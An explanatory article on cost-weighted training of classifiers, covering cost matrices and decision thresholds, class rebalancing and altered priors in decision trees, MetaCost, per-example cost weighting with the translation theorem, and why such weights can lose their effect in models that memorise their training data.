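# Cost-weighted empirical risk minimisation: weighting training examples by the cost of misclassifying them, and why the weights can stop working in networks that memorise their training data

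## Unequal error costs and the weighted training objective

Cost-weighted empirical risk minimisation trains a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, when some mistakes do more harm than others. Ordinary training counts every mistake on the training examples equally. The weighted version multiplies the penalty on each example by the cost of misclassifying it, so more harmful mistakes add more to the total penalty. The idea goes back to work on decision trees in the 1980s, and engineers now use it with neural networks.

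Medical diagnosis is the standard example of unequal error costs. A pneumonia detector takes a chest X-ray and outputs the probability that the patient has pneumonia. A false alarm inconveniences a healthy patient, while a miss can leave a dangerous infection untreated. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) consider a detector for which a miss has 99 times the cost of a false alarm.

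### Costs and the decision threshold

A cost matrix is a table that gives the cost of each predicted class for each true class. Write c with two subscripts, the prediction first and the truth second, so that c₀₁ is the cost of predicting class 0 when the truth is class 1. With pneumonia as class 1, the detector's matrix is:

| | Truth: healthy (0) | Truth: pneumonia (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict healthy (0) | c₀₀ = 0 | c₀₁ = 99 |
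| Predict pneumonia (1) | c₁₀ = 1 | c₁₁ = 0 |

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the decision rule that follows from such a table. Let p be the probability that a patient has pneumonia. Predicting pneumonia has an expected cost of (1 − p)c₁₀ + p c₁₁, and predicting health has an expected cost of (1 − p)c₀₀ + p c₀₁. The first is no larger than the second when

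(1 − p)(c₁₀ − c₀₀) ≤ p(c₀₁ − c₁₁).

Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the decision threshold, the probability above which the classifier should predict the positive class:

p* = (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁).

The detector's threshold is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. If a patient has a 5% chance of pneumonia, sending them home has an expected cost of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, while raising the alarm has an expected cost of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The detector should therefore raise the alarm, even though the patient probably does not have pneumonia. A classifier built to maximise accuracy would use a threshold of 0.5 and send the patient home.

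The formula applies only when a wrong answer costs more than the right one in each column (c₁₀ > c₀₀ and c₀₁ > c₁₁). If only one of these conditions fails, the best policy is to give every patient the same answer. When both hold, the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two differences, c₁₀ − c₀₀ and c₀₁ − c₁₁, so doubling every cost or converting to another currency doesn't change it.

A matrix can pass these checks and still make no economic sense. Elkan's example is the German credit dataset, a collection of loan applicants that circulated with this cost matrix:

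| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Approve the loan | 5 | 0 |

Denying a loan doesn't change how much money the bank has, whoever the applicant is, so the two entries in the top row should be equal. The 1 is an opportunity cost, the profit the bank gave up by turning away a good customer. It is measured from a baseline in which the bank already had that profit, whereas the 5 for a defaulter is a loss measured from the bank's position before the loan.

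Elkan tests the matrix on two groups of four customers. The first group has one customer for each cell. The bank earns 1 from the good customer it approved and loses 5 on the defaulter it approved, for a net loss of 4. In the second group, all four customers receive loans and repay them, so the bank gains 4. The bank's results for the two groups differ by 8 under any consistent accounting, but the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

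A coherent matrix has 0 in both "deny" cells, 5 for an approved defaulter and −1 for an approved customer who repays. It gives totals of 4 for the first group and −4 for the second. The published matrix adds 1 for every creditworthy applicant (two in the first group, four in the second), whatever the bank decides. Since no decision can change this added amount, both matrices lead to the same threshold, which is to refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 1/6. The error therefore doesn't affect individual decisions, but it makes the totals wrong, which matters when a bank asks whether its lending is profitable or compares policies across different groups of applicants. Elkan recommends accounting in benefits, measured from the position before the decision, because that baseline is easy to keep track of.

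### From ordinary to weighted training

A threshold brings in the costs after training. Weights bring them in during it.

Training uses a loss function ℓ(f(x), y), which scores the output f(x) of a model f on an input x against the true label y. A loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one changes only in jumps, so it has no useful slope for training methods that improve a model in small steps. Practitioners therefore minimise a smooth surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. The loss on a pneumonia case is about 0.1 if the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01.

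What a hospital wants is a low expected loss on future patients. Nobody can compute that, because nobody knows the distribution the patients come from. As Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out, the substitute is the average loss over the n labelled examples at hand, the empirical risk:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing, from some family of models, the one that makes this average smallest. The cost-weighted version changes one thing:

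(1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where cᵢ is the cost of misclassifying example i. In the detector's training set cᵢ is 99 for every X-ray with pneumonia and 1 for every X-ray without. A weight of 99 adds as much to the sum as 99 copies of the same image would, which ties the method to the older practice of changing the class proportions in the training set.

If correct answers also carry a cost, the right weight for an example is the cost of misclassifying it minus the cost of classifying it correctly, which is c₀₁ − c₁₁ for a positive example and c₁₀ − c₀₀ for a negative one. These weights are right because, as *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) shows, the total cost of a batch of decisions is the number of misses times the first difference, plus the number of false alarms times the second, plus a fixed sum that even a perfect classifier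 would incur. Both versions of the bank's matrix give weights of 5 and 1.

The costs can be sums of money. *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function* (2020) gives an example in which a missed disease costs $100 and a false positive costs $5, and puts those two numbers directly into the cross-entropy formula.

To see what the weights do to a model's output, take a group of patients whose scans look alike. A fraction η of them have the disease, and the model gives them all the same probability q. With a weight of c on positive cases and 1 on negative ones, the expected cross-entropy is

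−cη log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q),

and setting its derivative to zero gives

q = cη / (cη + 1 − η).

This q is above one half exactly when η is above 1/(1 + c). For c = 99 that is 0.01, the same threshold as before. The hospital can therefore reach the same decisions by training without costs and raising the alarm at 1%, or by training with a weight of 99 and raising it at 50%. However, the weighted model gives patients with a 5% chance of disease an output of 0.84, so its outputs are no longer calibrated, meaning that they don't match observed frequencies. *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026) applies this formula in a system that drafts radiology reports. The system answers yes or no for each possible finding, and a separate weight for each finding shifts the threshold for answering yes.

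With more than two classes, a single number per example cannot represent the costs of all the possible mistakes. *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pharmacy, where handing a patient glipizide, which lowers blood sugar, instead of the sleeping medicine trazodone is more dangerous than the reverse mistake, and other mix-ups have their own costs. Their cost-weighted objective therefore multiplies the probability of each wrong answer by the cost of that confusion. An older shortcut, which Autor and colleagues find in the decision-tree literature from 1984 onwards, adds up the costs of all the possible mistakes for a given true class and uses the sum as the weight. This keeps the formula simple, but it treats a harmless mix-up and a deadly one alike whenever the true class is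 the same.

### Three sources of weights

The general term for the number that multiplies an example's loss is "importance weight". Besides error costs, importance weights have two common sources.

Training examples can also be weighted to correct for class frequency. If only one X-ray in a hundred shows pneumonia, the healthy images dominate the average loss, so many practitioners weight each class by the inverse of its frequency to make both classes contribute equally. Another reason to use weights is a shift between the training data and the data the model will be used on. Kimura and Hino give the weight for this shift as p_te(x)/p_tr(x), the density of an input in the test population divided by its density in the training population. Averaging the weighted loss over the training population cancels p_tr and leaves the expected loss on the test population. This works when the relation between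 inputs and labels stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. If only the class proportions change, the ratio becomes p_te(y)/p_tr(y). Inverse-frequency weights are the special case where the test population is assumed to have equal numbers in every class.

Once the weights are in the formula, it makes no difference to training whether they came from error costs or class imbalance. In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) rebuilt a well-known pneumonia detector on 112,120 chest X-rays and gave the pneumonia class 0.99 of the total weight. That figure is close to the inverse-frequency weight in the original detector, so a ratio of 99 to 1 can come from the rarity of pneumonia alone. Autor and colleagues say that costs, class imbalance or both could justify their own ratio.

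Findings about how weights change a model therefore tend to hold whatever the reason for choosing the weights. If a weight of 99 leaves a network unchanged, it does so whether the 99 reflects costs or class imbalance. Findings about whether weights help carry over less well, because studies measure success differently. Lombardo and colleagues separate research that tries to lower real costs from research that uses "costs" to counter class imbalance and then reports accuracy or a similar score on rebalanced data. They prove that, if correct answers cost nothing, the two goals coincide only when c₀₁/(c₀₁ + c₁₀) roughly equals the share of negative examples in the data. The detector, for which a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, meets this condition if 1% of patients have pneumonia. If a miss cost only 9 times as much, inverse-frequency weights would overstate the relative cost of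 a miss elevenfold.

Much of the deep-learning evidence concerns class imbalance rather than unequal error costs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) lists cost-sensitive learning among the remedies for imbalance, and *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems* (2021) cites several deep-learning studies that set misclassification costs from the training data to handle imbalance. Theoretical work often focuses on imbalance too. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) starts with an arbitrary weight for each example, then narrows this to a weight of 1 for the majority class and a larger one for the minority. Even the weights in the CT reporting system are set to reach a chosen threshold rather than to reflect an estimate of the harm a missed finding does to a patient.

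To account for both error costs and class frequencies, Lombardo and colleagues weight each class by its error cost times the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains the detector on a collection in which 10% of patients have pneumonia, then installs it in a clinic where 1% do. The frequency ratios are 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 for pneumonia and 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 for healthy patients. With error costs of 99 for pneumonia and 1 for healthy patients, the weights are 9.9 and 1.1, a ratio of 9 to 1.

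The opposite mistake is to apply an inverse-frequency correction out of habit. If 1% of the training examples are pneumonia cases, the correction weights them 99 to 1, and multiplying by the 99-to-1 cost ratio gives 9,801 to 1. That weighting would suit a clinic where half the patients had pneumonia.

### Models that memorise their training data

An overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit every label in its training set. Training data are separable when some model in the chosen family classifies all of them correctly. A model interpolates, or memorises, its training data when it classifies all of them correctly, with a training loss near zero.

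A family of models can separate a finite sample even when the classes themselves are not distinct. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, flipped the labels of 5% of their training photographs of cats and dogs. No rule could then classify every new photograph correctly, but the sample remained separable.

A network with enough capacity to memorise random labels can still generalise when trained on real ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes an image network with about 1.6 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Without weight decay or random cropping, two common guards against overfitting, the network correctly classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images. When the training labels were replaced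 with random ones, the network again reached 100% on the training set, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing would give.

A learner can memorise wrong labels and still classify new inputs well. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, built one that keeps its training sample as a look-up table. For an input in the table, it returns the stored label, right or wrong. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples that match it on the one informative feature. On a task where random label flips give even the best classifier a 15% error rate, this learner's error rate on new inputs was only 0.1 percentage points above the best. A fully grown decision tree, with the same near-zero training error, was 13.1 points above the best. Both had stored the wrong labels, but the tree did worse because those labels had more influence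 on its predictions for other inputs.

Real networks have no such explicit division, and researchers still dispute why they often predict well. Many parameter settings fit the same data perfectly, and the training algorithm ends at one of them. The algorithm's tendency to reach a particular kind of solution is called its implicit bias. A popular explanation holds that this bias favours simple models and that simple models predict well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to good prediction, so the second claim is an assumption. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) cites evidence that, in many realistic settings, memorising noise adds an error proportional to the unavoidable error.

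Memorisation poses a more basic problem for cost weights. Byrd and Lipton start from a case in which weights clearly matter, a straight line fitted to data from a curve. The line must miss some points, and the weights influence which. If a network fits every training X-ray, there are no misses for the weights to influence. Chen and colleagues show algebraically that when correct answers cost nothing, the weighted and ordinary objectives are both minimised by assigning a probability of 1 to every true label. The formula for q gives the same result. If each X-ray occurs once in the training set, with one label, the observed η is either 0 or 1, and q doesn't depend on c at either value.

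The network will still miss pneumonia in some new patients, and each miss will still cost 99 times as much as a false alarm. But if it classifies every training example correctly, there are no training errors left for the weights to trade off. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the weights still multiply a small loss on each example. Byrd and Lipton concluded that any effect of the weights must come through the course of optimisation, which determines which of the many perfect fits training reaches.

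## Changing class proportions to reflect costs, 1984 to 2001

Researchers first built error costs into decision trees, long before large neural networks. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of questions, such as whether a patient has a fever. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the predicted class. The training program grows the tree from the top, picking the question that best separates the classes among the training examples, then doing the same within each branch. Bradford, Kunz and colleagues (1998) point out in *Pruning Decision Trees with Misclassification Costs* that a fully grown tree makes no errors on its training data if no two identical examples have different labels. Trees can therefore memorise their data just as networks can. To make the tree predict better on new examples, a second stage usually prunes it by replacing some branches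 with single leaves.

### Altered priors

In *Splitting Rules*, a chapter of their 1984 book on classification and regression trees, Breiman, Friedman and colleagues accounted for costs in two ways when choosing a tree's questions. Both ways change how the program scores a question.

Tree programs score questions by impurity rather than by how far they reduce the total cost of errors, because a useful question may not reduce that cost. Therneau and Atkinson (2019), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, the guide to a widely used program based on the 1984 book, describe a case in which 80% of the examples belong to class 1. A question divides them into one branch with 54% in class 1 and another with 100%. Both branches still predict class 1, so the number of errors stays the same, even though the question has separated out a group that contains only class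 1. Impurity is zero when a branch contains only one class and highest when the classes are evenly mixed. A common measure is the Gini index, which for two classes is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of one class.

The first of the two methods puts the costs inside the Gini index. It multiplies the shares of each pair of classes by the cost of confusing them and adds up the results. With two classes this gives (c₀₁ + c₁₀)p(1 − p). The costs appear only as a sum, which scales every question's score equally and so doesn't affect which question is chosen. A detector for which misses cost 99 times as much as false alarms would use the same questions as one with the costs reversed.

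The second method, altered priors, does distinguish between the two. A prior here is the frequency that the program assumes for a class. The expected cost of a leaf depends on the prior of a class and the cost of misclassifying it only through their product, so doubling the cost has the same effect as doubling the frequency. If π(y) is the original prior of class y and c(y) is the cost of misclassifying an example of that class, the altered prior is

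π′(y) = π(y)c(y) / Σₖ π(k)c(k).

Suppose 1% of the patients in the pneumonia detector's training data have the disease. Multiplying each class's proportion by its misclassification cost gives 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 for pneumonia patients and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for healthy patients, so both altered priors are 0.5. The program then chooses questions with the ordinary impurity measure, as if half the patients had pneumonia.

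Therneau and Atkinson give a second justification. Suppose there are three classes, and misclassifying a member of class 1 costs twice as much as misclassifying a member of either other class. The hardest group to label has one fifth of its members in class 1 and two fifths in each of the others, because every label then has the same expected cost. Altered priors turn these shares into equal thirds, where the impurity measure is highest.

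### Collapsing the cost matrix into class weights

Altered priors need one cost per class. A two-class cost matrix supplies these numbers directly. With more classes, Breiman and colleagues use the summing shortcut described earlier:

c(y) = Σ c(y′, y), summed over every wrong prediction y′.

A test script from the R Project, which maintains the statistical software that Therneau and Atkinson's program runs in, contains a three-class example with these costs:

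| | Truth: class 1 | Truth: class 2 | Truth: class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict class 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Predict class 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Predict class 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The script starts with priors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying them by the sums gives 0.8, 2.4 and 1.0, and dividing by their total gives altered priors of 4/21, 12/21 and 5/21. Class 2 rises from 30% to 57% of the assumed population.

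Mistaking class 2 for class 1 costs 2 and mistaking it for class 3 costs 6, but the altered priors use only the sum, 8. They would be the same if both mistakes cost 4 or if the two costs were swapped. Therneau and Atkinson show that the method is exact only when, for each true class, every mistake costs the same.

In *Inducing Cost-Sensitive Trees via Instance Weighting*, Ting measured how well these collapsed costs work in practice. Ting gave each training example a weight proportional to c(y), scaled so that the weights added up to the number of examples, and trained C4.5, a standard tree-building program, on the weighted examples. Most of the cost matrices contained random whole numbers from 1 to 10. The weights reduced the cost of errors on new data by an average of 38% on twelve two-class datasets and 2% on ten datasets with more classes.

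Ting attributed the difference to the collapsed matrix, but the two groups of datasets could have differed in other ways. Zhou and Liu (2006), in *On Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Learning*, made a cleaner comparison by trying different weights on the same data. They also worked out when suitable class weights exist, and followed the paper with a journal article of the same title in 2010.

Zhou and Liu start from the two-class case, where the weights of the classes should be in the same ratio as the costs of misclassifying them. They require this to hold for every pair of classes. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of classes 1 and 2, then w₁/w₂ must equal the cost of mistaking class 1 for class 2 divided by the cost of mistaking class 2 for class 1. With k classes, this gives k(k − 1)/2 equations for k weights. Suitable weights exist only if the rank of the system, the number of independent equations,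 is less than k. Zhou and Liu call a cost matrix consistent if it meets this condition.

The matrix in the R script is inconsistent. Classes 1 and 2 need equal weights, because confusing them costs 2 in either direction. But class 1 needs twice the weight of class 3, and class 2 needs six times the weight of class 3. No three weights satisfy all these conditions. If the 6 in the matrix were a 2, weights in the ratio 2:2:1 would work.

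Adding up the costs can give the wrong weights even for a consistent matrix. If the 2 stays in place of the 6 and confusing classes 1 and 2 costs 10 in either direction, the pairwise ratios are unchanged, so the weights should still be 2:2:1. But the sums are now 12, 12 and 2, which gives weights of 6:6:1.

Zhou and Liu compared summed weights with their own method on 20 datasets, using C4.5 and random costs. For consistent matrices they solved the equations and used the resulting weights. For inconsistent ones they trained a separate tree for each pair of classes, with its own two weights, and let the trees vote. The table counts the datasets on which each method significantly lowered costs compared with ordinary training:

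| | Summed weights | Zhou and Liu's method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent matrices | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Inconsistent matrices | 7 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Their method was significantly better than summed weights on 13 datasets in each series. It was significantly worse on one dataset, when the costs were inconsistent. The largest class in that dataset was over 40 times the size of the smallest.

Consistency ensures the right trade-off between any two classes, but the best decision can still depend on a third. In the consistent example with costs of 10, suppose an example has probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 for the three classes. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.90, 0.70 and 0.20, so a weighted classifier picks class 1, at an expected cost of 0.35 × 10 + 0.20 × 1 = 3.7. Picking class 3 has an expected cost of only 0.45 × 2 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.6. Class 3 is the least likely, but picking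 it avoids the risk of confusing the other two, which costs 10.

### MetaCost

*MetaCost* (Domingos, 1999) uses the whole cost matrix with any learning program, without changing the program. It relabels the training examples instead of weighting them.

MetaCost first estimates class probabilities for each training example using bagging, which draws many random samples from the training set with replacement, trains a model on each sample and averages the models' predictions. It then replaces each example's label with the one that has the lowest expected cost, and trains a single ordinary classifier on the relabelled data.

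If the bagged models give an X-ray a 5% probability of pneumonia, MetaCost labels it "pneumonia", even if the patient was healthy. A classifier that learns these labels will predict pneumonia for similar patients, although its training counts every error equally. MetaCost would label the three-class example above as class 3.

Waikato's *Metacost*, a documentation page for the Weka machine-learning software, gives an example in which correct predictions are rewarded with negative costs, −3 for class 1 and −6 for class 2. If an example has probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the three classes, MetaCost labels it class 2, because that label has an expected cost of −1.1, compared with −0.1 for class 1 and 0.3 for class 3. According to the page, applying the costs directly to the bagged models' probabilities should give similar results. MetaCost's advantage is that it produces a single model,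 which is faster to run and, if it is a tree, can be read.

Domingos tested MetaCost on a large collection of benchmark datasets and reports that it almost always greatly reduced costs compared with C4.5RULES, a rule-learning program that ignored costs, and with two ways of changing the class proportions.

Margineantu (2000), in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?*, ran a small independent test on an artificial problem with five classes. MetaCost and a direct method, which applied the costs to bagged probabilities, both produced lower costs than a tree trained with class weights in every comparison. The two methods did not differ significantly from each other, which fits Waikato's description. The test can't show how much of the gain came from using the full cost matrix, because both methods also used bagging and the weighted tree did not.

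MetaCost also depends on the models giving some training labels a probability below 1. If they assign a probability of 1 to every original label, and correct predictions always have the lowest cost, MetaCost changes no labels and the final classifier is the same as one trained without costs.

### Elkan's rebalancing theorem

With two classes, changing the class proportions remained the most common way to make a classifier sensitive to costs. Elkan observed that nobody had published a general formula for doing it correctly, and supplied one in 2001. The formula covers a learning program that uses a probability threshold of p₀, usually 0.5, when the costs call for a threshold of p*. To make the program's decisions match p*, multiply the number of negative training examples by

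[p* / (1 − p*)] · [(1 − p₀) / p₀].

The proof rests on a second theorem, about what happens to a probability when the base rate, the share of positive examples in the population, changes. Suppose an example has a probability p of being positive in a population with base rate b. If the base rate becomes b′ and nothing else changes, the new probability is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′).

The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, the probability that an example is positive divided by the probability that it is negative. By Bayes' rule, the odds for an example are the odds in the population, b/(1 − b), multiplied by a ratio r that measures how much more common such examples are among positives than among negatives. Changing the base rate leaves r alone, so

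p′/(1 − p′) = [b′/(1 − b′)] · [(1 − b)/b] · p/(1 − p),

and solving for p′ gives Elkan's formula.

The rebalancing theorem follows in two steps. Multiplying the number of negatives by k divides the population odds by k, and therefore divides the odds for every example by k. An example that was exactly at p* should now be exactly at p₀, so

p₀/(1 − p₀) = (1/k) · p*/(1 − p*),

and solving for k gives the factor in the theorem.

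For the pneumonia detector, p* is 0.01 and p₀ is 0.5, so the factor is (0.01/0.99) × 1 = 1/99. Suppose the hospital has 100,000 X-rays, of which 1,000 show pneumonia. It can keep all the pneumonia X-rays and a random 1,000 of the 99,000 healthy ones, or keep every X-ray and give each healthy one a weight of 1/99. Either way, the base rate rises from 1% to 50%. The base-rate formula then turns a 5% probability of pneumonia into 84%, the same output that the weighted cross-entropy produced.

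Elkan warns against applying the factor in the wrong direction. It applies to the negatives in the original training set, and reversing it would multiply the healthy X-rays by 99 instead. The hospital must also keep the mix of patients within each class the same. If it deleted mostly X-rays of young patients, for example, the remaining healthy group would no longer resemble the original, and the theorem would not apply.

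The base-rate theorem is also useful by itself. A hospital that trained its detector on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients can use the theorem to adjust the detector's outputs for a clinic where 1% of patients are sick, without retraining.

### Effects on naive Bayes and decision trees

Both theorems describe true probabilities, which a real program can only estimate. Elkan went on to ask how much rebalancing changes what standard programs learn.

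One of these programs is naive Bayes, which learns a separate description of each class and assumes that, within a class, the features of an example are independent. It calculates probabilities from these descriptions and the class frequencies. Rebalancing changes the frequencies but not the descriptions, so it has almost the same effect as moving the threshold. Naive Bayes tends to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1, but it usually ranks examples in the right order. Elkan therefore recommends testing different thresholds on data and using the best one, and sees no reason to expect rebalancing to improve the decisions.

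For decision trees, Elkan treats growing and pruning separately. He proves that with one particular impurity measure, √(p(1 − p)), changing the class proportions has no effect on which questions the program chooses. Let P(a) be the share of examples with answer a, and let P(a|1) and P(a|0) be the shares among positives and negatives. The score of a question is the average impurity over its answers, Σ P(a)√(P(1|a)P(0|a)). Bayes' rule turns this into

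√(b(1 − b)) · Σ √(P(a|1)P(a|0)).

The base rate b appears only in the factor at the front, which is the same for every question. With the Gini index, P(a) doesn't cancel, so the base rate can affect the choice of question.

Two invented X-ray signs show the difference. Haziness appears in 80% of pneumonia patients and 20% of healthy ones, and a dense patch appears in 50% and 1%. A lower score is better:

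| | Gini score, 1% pneumonia | Gini score, 50% pneumonia | Σ √(P(a\|1)P(a\|0)), any base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haziness | 0.0097 | 0.160 | 0.80 |
| Dense patch | 0.0083 | 0.171 | 0.77 |

Rebalancing the data from 1% to 50% makes a program that uses the Gini index switch from testing for the dense patch to testing for haziness. A program that uses the square-root measure tests for the patch at both proportions.

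Elkan argues that such effects are usually small because all the common impurity measures have similar shapes. This argument is less rigorous than his proof for the square root, but Breiman and colleagues had also found that a finished tree's error rate depended little on which reasonable measure the program used. A tree that tests for haziness first can still test for the patch next.

Pruning is much more sensitive to class proportions. When one class is rare, C4.5 often prunes the whole tree to a single leaf that gives every example the common label, which is useless if missing the rare class has a high cost. Bradford and colleagues give the example of a branch containing 100 patients, five of them sick, where a false alarm costs 1 and missing a sick patient costs 10. The branch finds all five sick patients but raises five false alarms, for a total cost of 5. Replacing it with a leaf labelled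 "healthy" also produces five errors, so a program that counts errors will prune it. But those errors are now missed sick patients, and the cost rises to 50.

Ting's experiments also suggest that pruning affects costs. Altered priors and example weights grow the same tree, but Ting's version with altered priors then pruned it as if all examples had equal weight. Averaged over the twelve two-class datasets, costs were 30% lower when pruning also used the weights.

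Drummond and Holte, in *C4.5, Class Imbalance, and Cost Sensitivity*, later found that the way the proportions are changed also matters. Under Elkan's theorem, copying positives and deleting negatives are equivalent if they produce the same ratio. But in C4.5, deleting examples produced trees that responded reasonably well to changes in cost, while adding copies often made little or no difference. On a set of 208 sonar readings of rocks and mines, the trees grown from different numbers of copies performed almost identically. Increasing the weight of one class had nearly the same effect as copying its examples.

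Drummond and Holte traced much of this to the rules C4.5 uses to stop growing and to prune, which depend on how many examples a branch contains. Deleting examples stops many branches from growing, and adding copies makes C4.5 prune less. On a set of credit applications, copying had made some difference, but most of it disappeared once they turned off pruning and let the tree grow until a leaf could hold a single example. Extra copies can't change the label of a leaf that already contains only one class. Cost weights can therefore lose most of their effect in a decision tree that fits its training data closely enough, as they can in a network.

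### Elkan's advice

Elkan concluded that users should train on the data without weighting or rebalancing it, then use the threshold formula to apply the costs to the predicted probabilities. This also lets a hospital revise its costs without training a new model.

Most leaves in a fully grown decision tree contain a single class, so their raw frequencies are 0 or 1 and moving the threshold doesn't change their predictions. Elkan therefore recommends leaving the tree unpruned but smoothing the frequencies at each leaf. A common method is the Laplace correction. For two classes, it estimates the probability of sickness as (s + 1)/(m + 2) when s of a leaf's m patients are sick. A leaf with ten sick patients and twenty healthy ones gets 11/32, or 0.34, instead of 0.33.

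Elkan relied on other people's experiments in the 2001 paper and tested none of this himself. Bradford and colleagues had compared pruning methods on ten two-class datasets, with mistakes on the rarer class costing 10 or 100 times as much as mistakes on the more common one. The Laplace correction helped every method, and unpruned trees did about as well as pruned ones. The main benefit of pruning was smaller trees, sometimes a tenth of the size.

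The correction can be too strong when costs are very unequal. A leaf with m healthy patients and no sick ones gets a probability of sickness of 1/(m + 2), which is below the detector's 1% threshold only if m is at least 99. The detector would raise the alarm for any patient who reached a smaller leaf, even if all the training patients in it were healthy.

Ting had also found a result that seems to contradict Elkan's advice. When both weighted and unweighted trees predicted the class with the lowest expected cost, the weighted trees' costs were still 14% lower on the two-class datasets. However, Ting pruned the trees and didn't smooth the frequencies, so the unweighted trees were not the kind Elkan recommends. The weighted trees also counted the costs twice, once in the weights at each leaf and again in the decision rule, which makes the result hard to interpret. Neither study settles whether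 Elkan's advice holds for other kinds of model. Autor and colleagues later tested the same approach on neural networks.

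## Weighting each example by its own cost, 2003

A cost matrix gives every missed pneumonia the same cost, but in many applications the cost varies from case to case. A charity that leaves a former donor off its mailing list loses whatever that person would have given, which may be $5 or $200. *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting* (Zadrozny, Langford and Abe, 2003) gave each training example its own cost and showed how to use these costs with any two-class learning program.

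One of the two test cases was a real charity mailing. In June 1997 the Paralyzed Veterans of America, a US charity, wrote to people who had last donated one to two years earlier. The organisers of KDD-CUP-98, a competition held with the KDD-98 data-mining conference, used the results for their task. KDD Cup's *Documentation to Accompany KDD-CUP-98* (1998) lists 95,412 people in the training set, of whom 4,843 donated. Their gifts ranged from $1 to $200 and averaged $15.62, and each letter cost $0.68. Leaving out someone who would have given $20 therefore costs $19.32, and writing to someone who gives nothing costs $0.68.

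Using one average cost for all donors would be misleading. The charity had found that the people most likely to reply often gave the least, so a program that selected people only by how likely they were to reply would find mostly small donors.

### The translation theorem

Let D be the distribution that the examples come from. Each example has an input x, a label y and a cost c. The aim is to find a classifier h with a low expected cost,

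E_D[c · 1(h(x) ≠ y)],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let N = E_D[c] be the mean cost, and define a new distribution in which expensive examples are more common in proportion to their cost:

D̂(x, y, c) = (c/N) · D(x, y, c).

Dividing by N makes the probabilities add up to 1. The error rate of h under D̂ is then

E_D̂[1(h(x) ≠ y)] = Σ (c/N) · D(x, y, c) · 1(h(x) ≠ y) = (1/N) · E_D[c · 1(h(x) ≠ y)],

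which completes the proof. Since N doesn't depend on h, the classifier with the fewest errors under D̂ also has the lowest expected cost under D. Zadrozny and colleagues called this the translation theorem. *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (2008), which builds on it, calls it a folk theorem.

The charity's figures show how much the change of distribution matters. The costs in the training set add up to $133,962, an average of $1.40 per person. Two trivial policies compare as follows:

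| | Error rate under D | Cost of errors | Error rate under D̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to nobody | 5.1% | $72,375 | 54% |
| Write to everyone | 94.9% | $61,587 | 46% |

Writing to nobody is the correct decision for 95% of people, but it is the more expensive policy and has the higher error rate under D̂.

The theorem also removes the need to predict the size of each gift. Take a group of people with similar records, and suppose that a fraction p of them donate and that their gifts average g dollars. Under D̂, "write" is the better answer for this group when

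p(g − 0.68) > (1 − p) · 0.68,

which simplifies to pg > 0.68. The charity should write when the expected gift exceeds the postage. To apply this rule as a threshold after training, it would need estimates of both p and g for every new person. A weighted classifier only has to answer yes or no, because the weights have already brought the gifts into training.

However, the theorem concerns errors over the whole distribution D̂, and a learning program has only a finite sample to train on. If a classifier has an error rate of ε on new draws from D̂, its expected cost is Nε. The theorem doesn't provide a way to make ε small, and a low error rate on the training sample doesn't prove that ε is small, least of all for a model that memorises its training data.

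Later work sometimes leaves out this condition. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), about systems that hand some decisions to human experts, multiplies each example's training loss by its cost and describes the result as guaranteed to minimise misclassification cost. This guarantee can hold for the loss averaged over the whole population, but training minimises the loss on a sample.

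### Three ways to apply the weights

Some learning programs can use the weights directly. Naive Bayes adds up weights where it would otherwise count examples. Boosting trains a series of classifiers, each giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and it can start with the costs as weights instead of equal weights. Using weights directly keeps all the data in training, but the program must accept weights and handle them sensibly.

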